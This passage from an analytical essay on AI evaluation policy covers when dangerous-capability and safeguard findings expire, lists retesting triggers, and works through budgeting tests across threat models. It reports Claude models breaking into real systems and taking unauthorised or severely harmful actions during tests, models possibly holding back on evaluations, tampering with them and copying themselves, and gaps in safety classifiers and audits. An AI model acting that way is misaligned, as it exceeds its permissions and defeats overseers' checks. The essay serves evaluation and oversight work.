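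The human studies were probably still worth running, because the wider safeguards hinder legitimate research much more than the CB-1 filters do. In August, Anthropic admitted that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. If the safeguards prevent useful medical research, it is worth finding out whether they are needed.

It is less clear whether the result could have loosened the safeguards as well as tightened them. Anthropic applied the wider restrictions to Fable 5.1 even though it concluded that the model was below CB-2. If it had found that the model had crossed the threshold, it might have tightened the rules on which vetted scientists could use Mythos 5.1. To make a reassuring result equally useful, Anthropic would need to state how poorly a model must perform before it would relax the restrictions.

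### The November 2026 exercises

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, and again concluded that the model had not crossed CB-2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the system card's results from exercises with human participants. One scenario involved bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and the other involved rare-earth metals. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished in 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the plans without it would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. However, no plan had yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

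The human studies and the safeguards have changed together since Opus 5:

| Model | Release | Studies with human participants | Biological safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | Uplift trials and expert red teaming | ASL-3, as a precaution |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | None | ASL-3 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | Red teaming and a team exercise | Wider restrictions on Fable, relaxed for vetted users of Mythos |
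| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | Team exercises | Wider restrictions |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | November 2026 | Team exercises | Strong restrictions on Fable, relaxed for vetted users of Mythos |

Anthropic has therefore not simply been doing less testing. It also used expert red teaming and two uplift trials for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Opus 5 was an exception among the company's strongest models that year, and most of the testing that involves people now addresses a threshold the company has not yet crossed.

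Mowshowitz agreed that Mythos 5.2 was probably below CB-2 but asked what result would have put it above. Scores rise a little with each model, Anthropic judges that they are not yet high enough, and nobody outside the company knows what score would be. He doubted that this method would give advance warning of a model that overcame the remaining weaknesses.

This criticism is strong because Anthropic could still call the next model's judgement poor even if graders estimated 30 working days for it and a plan scored 5 out of 10 for feasibility. A single number would be too crude for such a complicated ability, but the company could name a combination of results in advance, such as several teams of generalists producing plans that independent experts rate as feasible. Unless it names such results in advance, outsiders cannot tell whether an exercise could have changed the safeguards or only described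 the model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also records a change to the threshold for novel weapons, which makes it even harder for outsiders to compare decisions over time.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI reached the same position as Anthropic two months later. In July 2025 it decided to treat ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and carry out tasks, as having High capability in biology and chemistry. It had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and called the decision a precaution. It treated later models, such as the reasoning version of GPT-5, the same way.

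OpenAI had evidence that its models were getting close to the High threshold, though not that they had reached it, and it applied the safeguards for High without waiting for confirmation. After that, more tests for High could hardly have changed its safeguards, but tests for the Critical threshold, which resembles CB-2, still could. Neither cost nor scope was the reason for scaling back the High tests.

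Google DeepMind's framework sets early-warning levels below the levels of ability it considers critical, so that staff can take precautions before a model reaches a critical level. In August 2025 the company judged that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had enough knowledge of some stages of making biological or chemical weapons to reach the early-warning level. Because of this evidence, it added safeguards when it released the model and planned further tests to find out whether the model had reached the critical level. This approach has an advantage over Anthropic's original one. It treats the warning level and the critical level as separate findings, so people are less likely to conclude that a model is dangerous just because the company took a precaution.

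By contrast, OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025 because it considered persuasion outside the framework's scope. It had not found that persuasion was harmless or that tests of it were too expensive.

Under its previous framework, OpenAI could release a model only if the model's risk after safeguards was medium or lower. It had rated its o1 model medium for persuasion, and a rating one level higher would have blocked release until OpenAI reduced the risk. Persuasion tests were therefore potentially valuable when the company dropped the category, and the decision to drop it was sound only if OpenAI was right that persuasion cannot cause harm on the scale that the framework covers.

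Anthropic's later results are a reason to doubt that judgement. In July 2026 it tested whether a version of Opus 5 without safety training could run an influence campaign alone, and found it well below the level needed. In September the equivalent version of Mythos 5.1 scored within the range of the company's threshold for harmful manipulation. This was the saturated result that Anthropic called inconclusive, partly because the people the model tried to influence were simulated. Still, a developer that had no reason to run the test would not have learned that its model might have reached the threshold.

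## What reopens a settled question

A team that has stopped testing for a harm needs another way to notice when its conclusion is out of date. It can name reopening triggers, which are events that prompt the team to test the question again. The right triggers depend on the kind of finding, because some findings hold for many new models while others become outdated within weeks.

### Which findings carry over to new models

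If a model can do something, stronger successors usually can too, which is why Anthropic could assume that each new model had reached CB-1. A new model may lack the ability if its developer removed dangerous material from the training data or made the model much smaller. But if a team wrongly assumes that an ability has carried over, the only consequence is usually an unnecessary safeguard.

"This model cannot do X" has a much shorter life. Suppose a policy requires safeguards once a model's 50% time horizon (the length of task it completes half the time) reaches 40 hours. If the best current model has a horizon of 10 hours, its successors need two doublings to get there. At the recent pace of one doubling about every 3.6 months, the finding should last about seven months. In general:

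Months left = doubling time × log₂(threshold / highest plausible horizon)

The highest plausible horizon is the top of the confidence interval. If the interval reached 20 hours, the finding would last only 3.6 months. If it went past 40 hours, as it did for Claude Opus 4.6, there would be no finding to carry over.

Findings that a model cannot do something have also become harder to support. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, METR (2026) ran it on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still thought that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It based this judgment on seeing the model misread instructions and choose poor measures of success, on the general trend, and on a little information from Anthropic. The forecast was reasonable, but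 the next model would need a new one.

A finding that safeguards work can become false even if the model doesn't change. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had failed to notice an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company then retroactively raised its risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons, but only to "low". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* adds that Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, ran for about two weeks with no blocking classifiers for biology, on an access path that stayed open for several weeks. Anthropic contained that problem within 90 minutes of learning about it.

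Sending a harmless dummy request through every route to the model every day would probably have revealed the missing filters. Another virology test would not have, because every capability score that Anthropic had published could have been correct while the filters were missing.

Findings about alignment are less predictable than any of these and, as GPT-6.1 Astra showed, need checking again for each new model.

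### What makes a finding expire

A more capable model is the most obvious reason to reopen a settled question, but a finding can also become outdated while the model stays the same. Better elicitation or tools may bring out abilities that earlier testers missed, as they did with GPT-4 Turbo and the memory flaws. Zhang and Esposito point out that a supplier can also change the model it serves under a fixed version name. Evaluators should therefore record the exact version, tools and computing budget behind each result.

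Wider access can undermine a finding about safeguards. A developer may have tested its filters assuming that only vetted scientists would use the model. If it opens the model to the public, many more people will look for ways around the filters. If it publishes the weights, users can run the model without filters. New attacks can also undermine the finding, even if access stays the same, because testing covers only the attacks that the testers tried.

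A change in how people use a model can also reopen the question. In April 2026 Anthropic noted that people were using Mythos Preview more autonomously than any earlier model, which meant its mistakes could do more damage. Sometimes only the amount of use changes. Zara, micro1's agent, conducted nearly twice as many job interviews per week in September 2026 as in March. If an agent's workload doubles while its failure rate stays the same, it harms twice as many people, but a test of the failure rate would show no change.

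A question can also reopen when models get close to a higher threshold. Once models reached CB-1, Anthropic had to ask whether they had reached CB-2. Developers sometimes redefine a threshold too, as Anthropic did in August for novel weapons and for the automation of AI research. Evaluators then have to check whether models judged below the old threshold are also below the new one, which they can often do from existing results.

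Lastly, the decision may change even if the model does not. In the worked example, the 90% accurate test was worth nothing at a prior of 60%. If the safeguards cost 30 instead of 10, the developer would remove them after a reassuring result, and the same test would be worth 6.6. A developer should therefore reopen the question before dropping a costly safeguard.

### How often to retest something that drifts

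Some systems change a little all the time without an identifiable trigger. Zhang and Esposito calculated how often a company should retest such systems. They assume that a system's reliability changes by a random amount each week, so the company's uncertainty about it grows steadily. They measure this uncertainty as a variance, the average squared error of the company's estimate.

Let q be the uncertainty added each week, c the cost of a test, and κ (kappa) the weekly cost of each unit of uncertainty. If a test is very precise, uncertainty starts near zero and reaches qh after h weeks, so on average it is half of that. The weekly cost of testing every h weeks is therefore about:

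c/h + κqh/2

A longer interval makes the first part smaller and the second part larger. The total is lowest when the two parts are equal, which gives the best interval:

h\* = √(2c / κq)

Suppose a test costs 8 and κq is 0.25. The best interval is √(16 / 0.25), or 8 weeks, and tests and uncertainty each cost the company 1 a week. If the system drifts four times as fast, κq is 1 and the best interval only halves, to 4 weeks, because it depends on the square root of κq.

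The company doesn't need to get the interval exactly right. In the first case, testing every 4 weeks or every 16 weeks would cost 2.5 a week instead of 2. An estimate of the drift that is off by a factor of four is therefore still good enough for setting a schedule.

By the same approach, a test result stays useful for (D² − P₀) / q weeks, where D is the size of change the company cares about and P₀ is the uncertainty left just after the test. Zhang and Esposito set D to the largest change they saw when micro1 released a new version of Zara, and estimated that evidence about the agent stayed useful for about five weeks. Reviewers typically signed off their scores about a week after the interview, so roughly a fifth of that time had passed before anyone could use the result.

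Zhang and Esposito warn that the five-week estimate is imprecise because it depends on a few abrupt changes in one agent. The estimate doesn't justify a rule that AI evaluations stay valid for five weeks. A finding that a model knows virology may hold for years, much longer than a finding about filters, which can become outdated overnight.

Apparent drift can also come from the people doing the scoring. When two of Zara's reviewers scored the same batches, their scores differed by 0.79 standard deviations. The agent's whole improvement over five months was only 0.53 after correcting for the reviewers. When the stricter reviewer joined in May, most of that improvement disappeared from the uncorrected scores. Before a team reopens a question because a score has moved, it should check that the same people or the same software did the scoring. Teams can make this check if both reviewers score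 some of each batch.

The formula works badly when ability jumps. A new model may raise ability more in one day than drift changed it in a year. A company that tests every eight weeks would discover the jump four weeks late on average, and would waste tests when nothing had changed. It should test when the new model arrives and schedule regular tests only to catch unannounced changes. The few abrupt changes behind the five-week estimate suggest that even Zara did not drift as smoothly as the formula assumes.

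Kappa also depends on whether anyone would act on the result. The developer with a prior of 95% would keep the safeguards after any result, so more uncertainty does no harm. Kappa is therefore zero, and the formula gives an infinite interval. The schedule for an established risk should cover only what could still change a decision, such as whether the safeguards are working.

### How long a crossing can go unnoticed

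Even a team that tests every new model may find out late that one has crossed a threshold. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, modelled this delay. They assume that tests can miss an ability but never invent one, so the most dangerous ability that testers find is a lower bound on what the model can do. If the tests are equally sensitive at every level, the chance that testers have noticed the crossing once a model is a distance x past the threshold is:

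1 − e^(−kx)

Here k is the sensitivity of the tests. For illustration, if x is measured in doublings of the time horizon and k is 0.5, the chance of detection is 39% after one doubling past the threshold and 63% after two. It reaches 50% after about 1.4 doublings, which would take ten months if the horizon doubled every seven months and five months if it doubled every 3.6. The shorter delay is not reassuring, because the model would be just as far past the threshold when testers notice.

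*On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation* (Bova, 2025) later used METR's data to study what happens when a team cannot afford all the tests it needs. Bova projected the ability of AI systems at three-month intervals from 2025 to 2030, using METR's trend at the time, a doubling every seven months. In the same data, a task that takes people twice as long costs about twice as much to run. Bova defined an ideal evaluation as one with tasks ranging from those the model completes 90% of the time to those it completes 10%. In the simulation, a team that could not afford all of these tasks dropped the hardest ones first.

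Bova then compared two ways of using the results to decide whether a threshold had been crossed, which was a horizon of 2²⁰ seconds, or about 290 hours. One was METR's method of fitting a curve to successes and failures. The other was a weighted score, in which harder tasks earn more points and a total above a set level counts as crossing the threshold.

With METR's method, the simulated team detected the crossing on time even on a tight budget. With the weighted score, it needed close to the full budget to do so. On smaller budgets it detected the crossing late, and the smaller the budget, the more likely it was to miss the crossing entirely.

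For example, suppose a test has seven tasks that take people 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 hours, worth 1 to 7 points in that order, and that 22 of the 28 points count as a crossing. The longest task accounts for just over half of the total cost, so a team that loses half its budget has to drop it. The highest possible score is then 21, and no model, however capable, could reach the 22 needed for a crossing. With METR's method, the team could still estimate the horizon from the six remaining tasks, as long as the model failed some of them.

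The main lesson, that a team should not keep an old pass mark after removing the hard tasks, is sound. But the comparison is probably too favourable to METR's method, because Bova generated the simulated results from the same kind of curve that the method fits, and real models' results are less regular. When METR ran short of hard tasks in 2026, its intervals became too wide to place models against a threshold. Bova also measured the delay only in simulated runs where detection eventually happened, which leaves out the worst cases.

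Progress has since been faster than Bova and colleagues assumed. If a task costs twice as much when it is twice as long, the cost of running an ideal evaluation rises about threefold a year when models' time horizons double every seven months, and about tenfold when they double every 3.6 months. These estimates exclude the cost of writing the tasks and paying people to attempt them. Bova and colleagues recommended splitting funding between tests near the current frontier and tests of more severe dangers, so that some hard tests already exist when models become capable enough to need them.

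### Anthropic's 2026 reassessment of alignment risk

Anthropic reopened one of its conclusions in 2026. The previous summer, it had judged the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 to be very low but not negligible. It had also argued that this assessment covered later models within a specified scope, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Setting such a scope is a good way to apply a finding to later models, because readers know in advance when they should stop relying on it.

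In February 2026 Anthropic again rated the risk from misaligned models "very low". In April it reassessed the risk for Mythos Preview, which was much more capable than earlier models, and called it "very low, but higher than for previous models". It had also found errors in its own training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It considered these errors tolerable for a model of that ability, but thought the same standard of work would not be good enough for more capable models.

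On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations. A misconfiguration had left the test environment connected to the internet. Five days later, AISI reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of its own tests, where staff had deliberately given the model internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes both disclosures.

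Citing the incidents, Anthropic raised its rating to "low" in its 14 August risk report. The Next Web notes that the company thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", and attributes the change to uncertainty rather than new evidence. But the incidents were new evidence about how reliable those arguments were. In September, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe. If an audit misses a serious problem in one model, its clean results for other models deserve less weight.

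The incidents also led to new tests. Anthropic had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no permitted solution, so it built one. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so it is unclear how they would behave on a real network. Anthropic also recreated parts of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, which was sensible because one company's accident can reveal a gap in another's tests.

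*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is an outside review by METR staff from October. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they believed this mainly because the models' abilities were limited, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

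The review was fairly brief. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions while it reviewed their text.

Their reason for agreeing matters more for later models than the agreement itself. If a model is safe because it is well aligned or well guarded, a stronger successor may be safe for the same reason, though someone still has to check. If it is safe because it could not do much harm even if it tried, each gain in ability removes some of that protection. The agreement rests on this second reason, so it applies only to the models of July 2026. Anthropic has since released Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2, and extending the agreement to either would require new evidence. Anthropic lists among the limitations of its assessment that abilities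 and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

The reviewers' doubt about the methods also makes another "low" rating weaker evidence. Suppose this kind of assessment would rate 90% of truly low-risk models "low", but also 60% of higher-risk ones. Someone who put the chance of higher risk at 20% would lower it only to about 14% after another "low" rating. Repeating the assessment for each new model would provide little reassurance until the methods improved.

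A similar problem arose with the automation of AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But after seeing extensive non-public data, METR found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic's best tests of this ability had saturated by August, so a crossing could easily have gone unnoticed.

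Both reviews covered the models of 15 July, so the second appeared 16 weeks after that date. At the recent pace, the length of task the best models can complete doubles in about 16 weeks. Outside review can still show whether a developer's methods are good, but at this speed it comes too late to be the only check on a new model.

### Retesting triggers in company policies and the EU Code of Practice

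Early company policies set numerical triggers for retesting. In May 2024 Google DeepMind aimed to retest its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better training methods) and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Anthropic's October 2024 policy called for a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or after six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation. Outsiders could understand these rules, but effective compute is only a rough guide to dangerous abilities, and better tools can make a model much more capable without any new training.

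Later policies leave more to judgement. In February 2025 Google DeepMind replaced its numbers with a commitment to regularly test its most powerful models and any model that might show an exceptional increase in ability. OpenAI's 2025 framework ties reassessment to events. It covers models that could plausibly reach a new threshold, as well as changes in deployment, such as letting customers fine-tune a model or releasing its weights, if the existing safety reports would no longer apply. Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE, but a large gain in ability can bring a reassessment sooner, as its April assessment of Mythos Preview shows.

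The European Union's list is more detailed. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary code that developers can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. In its safety chapter, makers of the most advanced models commit to running light tests at trigger points throughout a model's life. Developers can define these points by time, stage of development, user access, the tools the model can reach, or the computing power used to train or run it.

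Developers who sign the code must also update their full risk assessment if they have reasonable grounds to think that something has materially undermined their case for the model's safety. The code's examples include further training, new tools, a changed use, better testing methods, evidence that the original tests were not valid, and a serious incident or near miss involving the model or a similar one. Developers must state in advance which foreseeable conditions would invalidate their safety case and so reopen the assessment.

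For their most capable models on the market, developers must send the EU's AI Office an updated report at least every six months, unless the model's abilities, tendencies and tools have not changed. This exemption makes sense for capability tests but less so for safeguards, which can fail while the model stays the same. The code has other triggers for an update, such as serious incidents, but they work only if someone notices the failure. Nobody at Anthropic noticed its classifier gap, which lasted more than six months.

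OpenAI's approach has a different weakness. Someone has to judge whether a new model has a plausible chance of reaching a threshold, which itself requires some measurement. This can be hard. Anthropic, for example, could not clearly rank Claude Opus 5 below Mythos 5 from its quick tests. A fixed date avoids the problem because testing starts whether or not anyone suspects a change. A good policy therefore needs event triggers to catch jumps, as well as fixed dates to catch changes that nobody noticed.

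The policy's scope also matters. METR (2026) prefers periodic assessments of a whole company to testing one model at its public release. This has become more important as companies keep strong models for internal use. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that in August 2026 Anthropic had no plan to release a model it called Model 2, which appeared to be more powerful than Mythos. A policy that required tests only at release would not have covered that model.

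### A specimen list of triggers

A trigger should be easy to watch for and specific enough that two people would agree on whether it has happened. Like the warning indicators that intelligence services use, it should start a review rather than change the decision by itself, so the safeguards stay in place while the team runs the test. Someone has to be responsible for watching each trigger.

The list below is for a developer that treats help with known biological weapons as an established risk and has not yet reached its threshold for novel ones. The numbers are illustrative, and each team should set its own based on the consequences of its decisions. None of the triggers leads to another round of virology questions for its own sake.

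| Trigger | Test it sets off |
|---|---|
| A new model beats the last one by more than 10 points on a short set of automated tests | A two-day exercise on novel weapons with biologists who have used the last model |
| The top of a model's time horizon interval comes within two doublings of a threshold | Longer tasks, ordered before a model reaches the threshold |
| Someone publishes a method that greatly improves a model's results | A rerun, with that method, of the tests that the model failed |
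| The developer plans to open the model to new users, allow fine-tuning or publish the weights | Attacks on the safeguards that would remain, by testers with the same access as the new users |
| An outsider reports a way around the filters | The same attack, and variations on it, against every product that uses those filters |
| A daily dummy request gets through a filter that should block it | A check of every route to the model, and a search of past chats for real misuse |
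| The model gets new tools or permission to work unsupervised for longer | Alignment tests with the same tools and running times |
| Any developer reports a serious incident or near miss | A recreation of the incident with current models |
| The developer redefines a threshold | A comparison of existing results with the new definition, then new tests only if the answer is unclear |
| The developer considers removing a costly safeguard | An uplift trial with current models, large enough to change the decision |
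| Six months pass without any other trigger | The short automated tests, a fresh attack on the safeguards and a review of this list |

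## How a small team can divide its effort among threat models

Several triggers can occur in the same month, and a small team won't have time for all the tests they require. It then has to choose between threat models, even if every test would be worth running on its own. Staff time usually runs out first. IFP, an American think tank, puts the full cost of one technical expert in the US government at about $350,000 a year. That is roughly $7,000 a week, so a test that takes one person six weeks costs about $40,000, excluding computing.

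### Four threats and six weeks

Suppose a team covers four threat models, each with the figures of the earlier worked example (a loss of 100, safeguards that cost 10 and a test that is right 90% of the time). Each threat needs its own safeguards. The priors and the length of the tests differ, and all the figures are invented:

| Threat model | Prior | Value of the test (EVSI) | Staff-weeks | Value per week |
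|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with known pathogens | 95% | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Attacks on company networks | 30% | 3.6 | 6 | 0.6 |
| Automated fraud | 5% | 3.1 | 2 | 1.6 |
| A model copying itself to outside servers | 0.5% | 0 | 4 | 0 |

The pathogen test is worth nothing because the developer would keep its safeguards after either result. The self-copying test is also worth nothing, because an alarming result would raise the risk only from 0.5% to 4.3%, still below the 10% threshold.

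The fraud test is worth more than twice as much per week as the network test. But a team with exactly six weeks can't run both, because the fraud test would leave only four weeks, too few for the network test. If the team has no other work for those four weeks, it should spend all six on the network test, which would gain 3.6 compared with 3.1 for the fraud test. If it has other work for them worth more than 0.5, it should run the fraud test.

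An unlikely but very large harm can take priority over a familiar one. If the loss from self-copying rose to 1,000 and safeguards against it still cost 10, they would be worth installing at any probability above 1%, and an alarming test result would justify them. The self-copying test would then be worth 3.5. In six weeks the team could test for both fraud and self-copying, for a total value of 6.6, and would skip the network test.

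This result depends heavily on the prior chance of self-copying, which is very hard to check. If that chance is 0.2% instead of 0.5%, the test is worth only 0.8, and at 0.1% it is worth nothing. Above 8.3%, the developer should install the safeguards without waiting for this test. A harm's size alone therefore does not justify including it in the plan. The figure of 1,000 is also only a judgement about how much worse one harm is than another.

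### Choosing a set of tests

Choosing the most valuable set of items that fits within a limit is known as the knapsack problem. Let vᵢ be the value of test i, wᵢ the weeks it takes and W the weeks available, and let xᵢ be 1 if the team runs the test and 0 if it doesn't. The team wants to:

maximise Σvᵢxᵢ, subject to Σwᵢxᵢ ≤ W

With the larger loss from self-copying, the best sets are:

| Weeks available | Best set of tests | Total value |
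|---|---|---|
| 2 | Fraud | 3.1 |
| 4 | Self-copying | 3.5 |
| 6 | Fraud and self-copying | 6.6 |
| 8 | Networks and fraud | 6.7 |
| 10 | Networks and self-copying | 7.1 |
| 12 | All three | 10.2 |

The fraud test has the highest value per week, but the 4-week and 10-week sets leave it out. Extending the work from six weeks to eight adds only 0.1 in value, while extending it from ten to twelve adds 3.1. A manager with ten weeks should therefore ask for two more. A manager with eight should probably run the six-week set and keep the other two weeks free, because a gain of 0.1 is far smaller than the error in the guesses used to calculate it.

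Four tests make 16 possible sets and ten make 1,024, few enough to compare in a spreadsheet. For a longer list, the team can take tests in order of value per week until the next one doesn't fit in the time available, then compare that set with the single most valuable test that would fit alone. The better of the two is worth at least half as much as the best possible set.

The method suits a team that chooses all its tests at once and can add up their values. It also assumes that any week of staff time can go to any test. If only one person can run the pathogen exercises and only two can attack networks, the team has a separate budget of weeks for each specialism.

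### Which proposal to explore first

Sometimes a team needs only one option and can't tell how good each is without looking into it. For example, it might have two proposals for a large uplift trial and money to run only one this year. A pilot study of either proposal costs 1 and would show what the full trial would be worth. The first proposal, on network attacks, is equally likely to be worth 8 or 4. The second, on an unfamiliar threat, has a 20% chance of being worth 20 and is otherwise worth nothing.

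The network proposal has the higher average, 6 against 4, but the team should pilot the unfamiliar one first. The economist Martin Weitzman proved the general rule in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979). Each option gets an index z, which solves:

c = E{ max(X − z, 0) }

Here c is the effort of looking into an option, and X is the value the option turns out to have. The index z is the value of a guaranteed alternative at which looking would just break even. For the network proposal, half of (8 − z) must equal 1, so z is 6. For the unfamiliar one, a fifth of (20 − z) must equal 1, so z is 15. The team explores the option with the highest index first and stops once it has found one worth more than every remaining index.

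The team pilots the unfamiliar proposal first. If it is worth 20, the team runs it without piloting the network proposal. If it is worth nothing, the team pilots the network proposal next. After subtracting the effort the pilots take, this order gains 7 on average, compared with 6.8 for the reverse order and 5 for piloting only the network proposal. This order is better because the team can drop the unfamiliar proposal after one pilot if the result is bad, so a small chance of a very good result adds a lot to the value of piloting it first.

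Weitzman's rule assumes that piloting one proposal gives no information about the other and that both remain available. A team can use it to choose one trial, or one replacement for a saturated test, but not to schedule tests that it has to repeat.

### Threats that change while nobody is looking

A team that leaves a threat model alone for a year may find that the answer has changed. Suppose thorough studies have just found that a model lacks two dangerous abilities. Better tools or new attack methods could bring out the first with a 2% chance each month, and the second with a 5% chance. The table shows how the risk grows and what the 90% accurate test from the worked example would be worth at each point:

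| Months since the study | Slow threat: risk | Value of a test | Fast threat: risk | Value of a test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.6 | 5% | 3.1 |
| 2 | 4% | 2.3 | 10% | 7.0 |
| 5 | 10% | 6.9 | 23% | 4.9 |
| 12 | 22% | 5.1 | 46% | 0.7 |

As a threat goes untested, the value of testing it rises at first but eventually falls to zero. If both threats have gone untested for two months, the team should test the fast one. After five months, the slow one is the better choice, because the fast threat is by then so likely to be real that the developer should already be installing safeguards.

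The mathematician Peter Whittle studied this kind of problem in *Restless Bandits* (1988). "Bandit" is an old nickname for a slot machine. In earlier work on which machine to play, idle machines stayed the same, but Whittle allowed them to change. In his approach, a threat's index is the monthly payment for leaving it alone that would make the team indifferent between testing it and waiting. The team then tests the threats with the highest indices.

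The team can calculate each index separately, which makes a large problem manageable. Unlike the table, the index also counts how a test now would affect later choices. But some problems have no consistent index, and even when one exists, the resulting schedule may not be the best one. The schedule tends to do well when there are many similar options, such as the same filter on dozens of products. A team with four threat models is unlikely to know the monthly rates well enough to use the index.

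### What survives without reliable numbers

Most evaluators could not fill in these tables with any confidence. If the risk of fraud is between 2% and 20%, the fraud test is worth between 0.6 and 7.2. If the risk of network attacks is between 15% and 45%, the network attack test is worth between 0.9 and 6.3. These ranges overlap too much to rank the two tests by value. But the pathogen test is worth nothing at any prior above 50%, so leaving it out is a much safer decision than ranking the other tests.

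A team can start by separating the tests that might change a decision from those that can't, and treat the order within the first group as provisional. It can compare whole plans instead of working down a ranked list, since that requires only rough values and honest estimates of time. When choosing a new threat to investigate, it should ask how useful the best plausible result would be. For each settled question, it can record the date of the last real test and a guess at how soon the answer could change.

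### When one test informs several threats

So far each test has informed one decision, but many threats depend on the same abilities. A model that could work alone on a computer for days might be better at breaking into networks, running frauds and copying itself. One general test of that ability would give some evidence about all of these threats.

Suppose three threats each have a prior of 10%, with the usual payoffs and separate safeguards. A dedicated test that is right 90% of the time is worth 7.2 for the one threat it covers. A general test that is right 70% of the time is worth 3.6 for each threat, or 10.8 in total. If each test takes six weeks, the general test is the better use of that time.

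The values of the two tests can't simply be added together. After a dedicated test for one threat, the estimated risk from that threat is either 50% or 1.2%, and the general test is too weak to move either figure across 10%, so it adds nothing for that threat. The team should run the general test first and use the result to decide where to run the dedicated test. The dedicated test is worth 5.3 after a worrying general result, which raises the estimated risk to 21%, and 2.7 after a reassuring one, which lowers it to 4.5%.

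Teams should group threat models by the decision they affect before estimating what any test is worth, because threats that share a safeguard require only one decision. Suppose three threats each have a 4% chance of causing a loss of 100, and one filter costing 10 would stop them all. The combined expected loss is 12, so the developer should install the filter. An analyst who considered each threat separately would reject it, because the expected loss from each is only 4.

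If a model recognises a general test and holds back, every conclusion based on that test is wrong, so a team needs at least some evidence from a different kind of test.

Britain's AI Security Institute divides its work on risk this way. According to its *Our Research Agenda*, some teams study particular dangers, such as cyber misuse, while others develop methods that apply to every danger, including statistical techniques and ways to elicit a model's best performance. Better elicitation improves many tests at once. In the example, raising a test's accuracy from 70% to 90% doubles its value for each threat.

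### The cost of building a test

A new threat model usually needs a new test, which can take far longer to build than to run. For example, a test might take 12 weeks to build and one week to run, with each run worth 3 units of value. If the test is useful for three AI models before it becomes too easy, it produces 9 units in 15 weeks, or 0.6 per week. If it is useful for ten, it produces 30 units in 22 weeks, or about 1.4 per week. Once the test exists, each additional run produces 3 units for one week of work.

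This makes tests for familiar harms look easy compared with tests for new ones, which is probably part of why evaluators keep testing for harms they already accept as established. Comparing only the remaining work is fair when both tests could change a decision, because the team can't recover the weeks it already put into the old test. But the team should weigh the work of building a new test against all the models the test is likely to be used on. If rerunning the old test couldn't change a decision, the small amount of work involved is not a reason to do it.

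How long a test will last is hard to predict. IFP assumes that government tests can run for many years before they need major updates, which would let an institute do most of the building first and then move its engineers to other work. That looks optimistic for tests of ability, since METR's enlarged set of software tasks was nearly saturated within weeks of its release. METR also had to redesign its trials of how much AI speeds up programmers. Some programmers refused to take part, or kept certain work out of the study, because they expected AI to speed that work up and did not want to do it without AI. Others were running several AI agents at once, so the time spent on any one task was no longer a good measure.

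Expertise also has a fixed cost. A team that lets its only biologist go because there is little biology work may need months to find another when a trigger for new measurement is met. It is worth paying to keep a specialist if hiring a new one would take longer than the decision allows. A small team can rarely afford a specialist for every threat, so it may do better to keep one in the field where questions reopen most often and arrange in advance for outside experts to cover the rest.

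### How METR sets priorities

Developers release more models than METR can measure with its well-known time-horizon test. METR gives priority to evaluations that people will use to assess risks from AI systems acting on their own. It warns that, because its capacity is limited, it may publish some measurements late and skip other releases. In May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 were among the recent models with no published time horizon.

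Staff time, not computing, limits how many models a small team can evaluate. The roughly 1,000 runs in one evaluation should take about a day, but the whole process takes at least one or two weeks because staff have to set up access to the model, find the tools that suit it, restart runs that break, and check whether successes were genuine. Evaluating another model therefore takes time that the same people could spend building harder tasks.

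METR's rule is sensible because it starts with the purpose of the result. METR makes exceptions, measuring some models to answer a research question or out of curiosity. It concentrates on autonomy and leaves biological weapons and fraud largely to others, which is reasonable as long as others are covering them.

METR's newer work also goes beyond measuring what models can do. In early 2026 METR, which was hiring heavily, was considering tests of whether models would take catastrophic actions. It had also begun to study whether models could tamper with their own evaluations. If they can, METR's other results are all less reliable, so studying tampering has some of the same advantage as a general test.

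### Priorities and budgets at the British and American institutes

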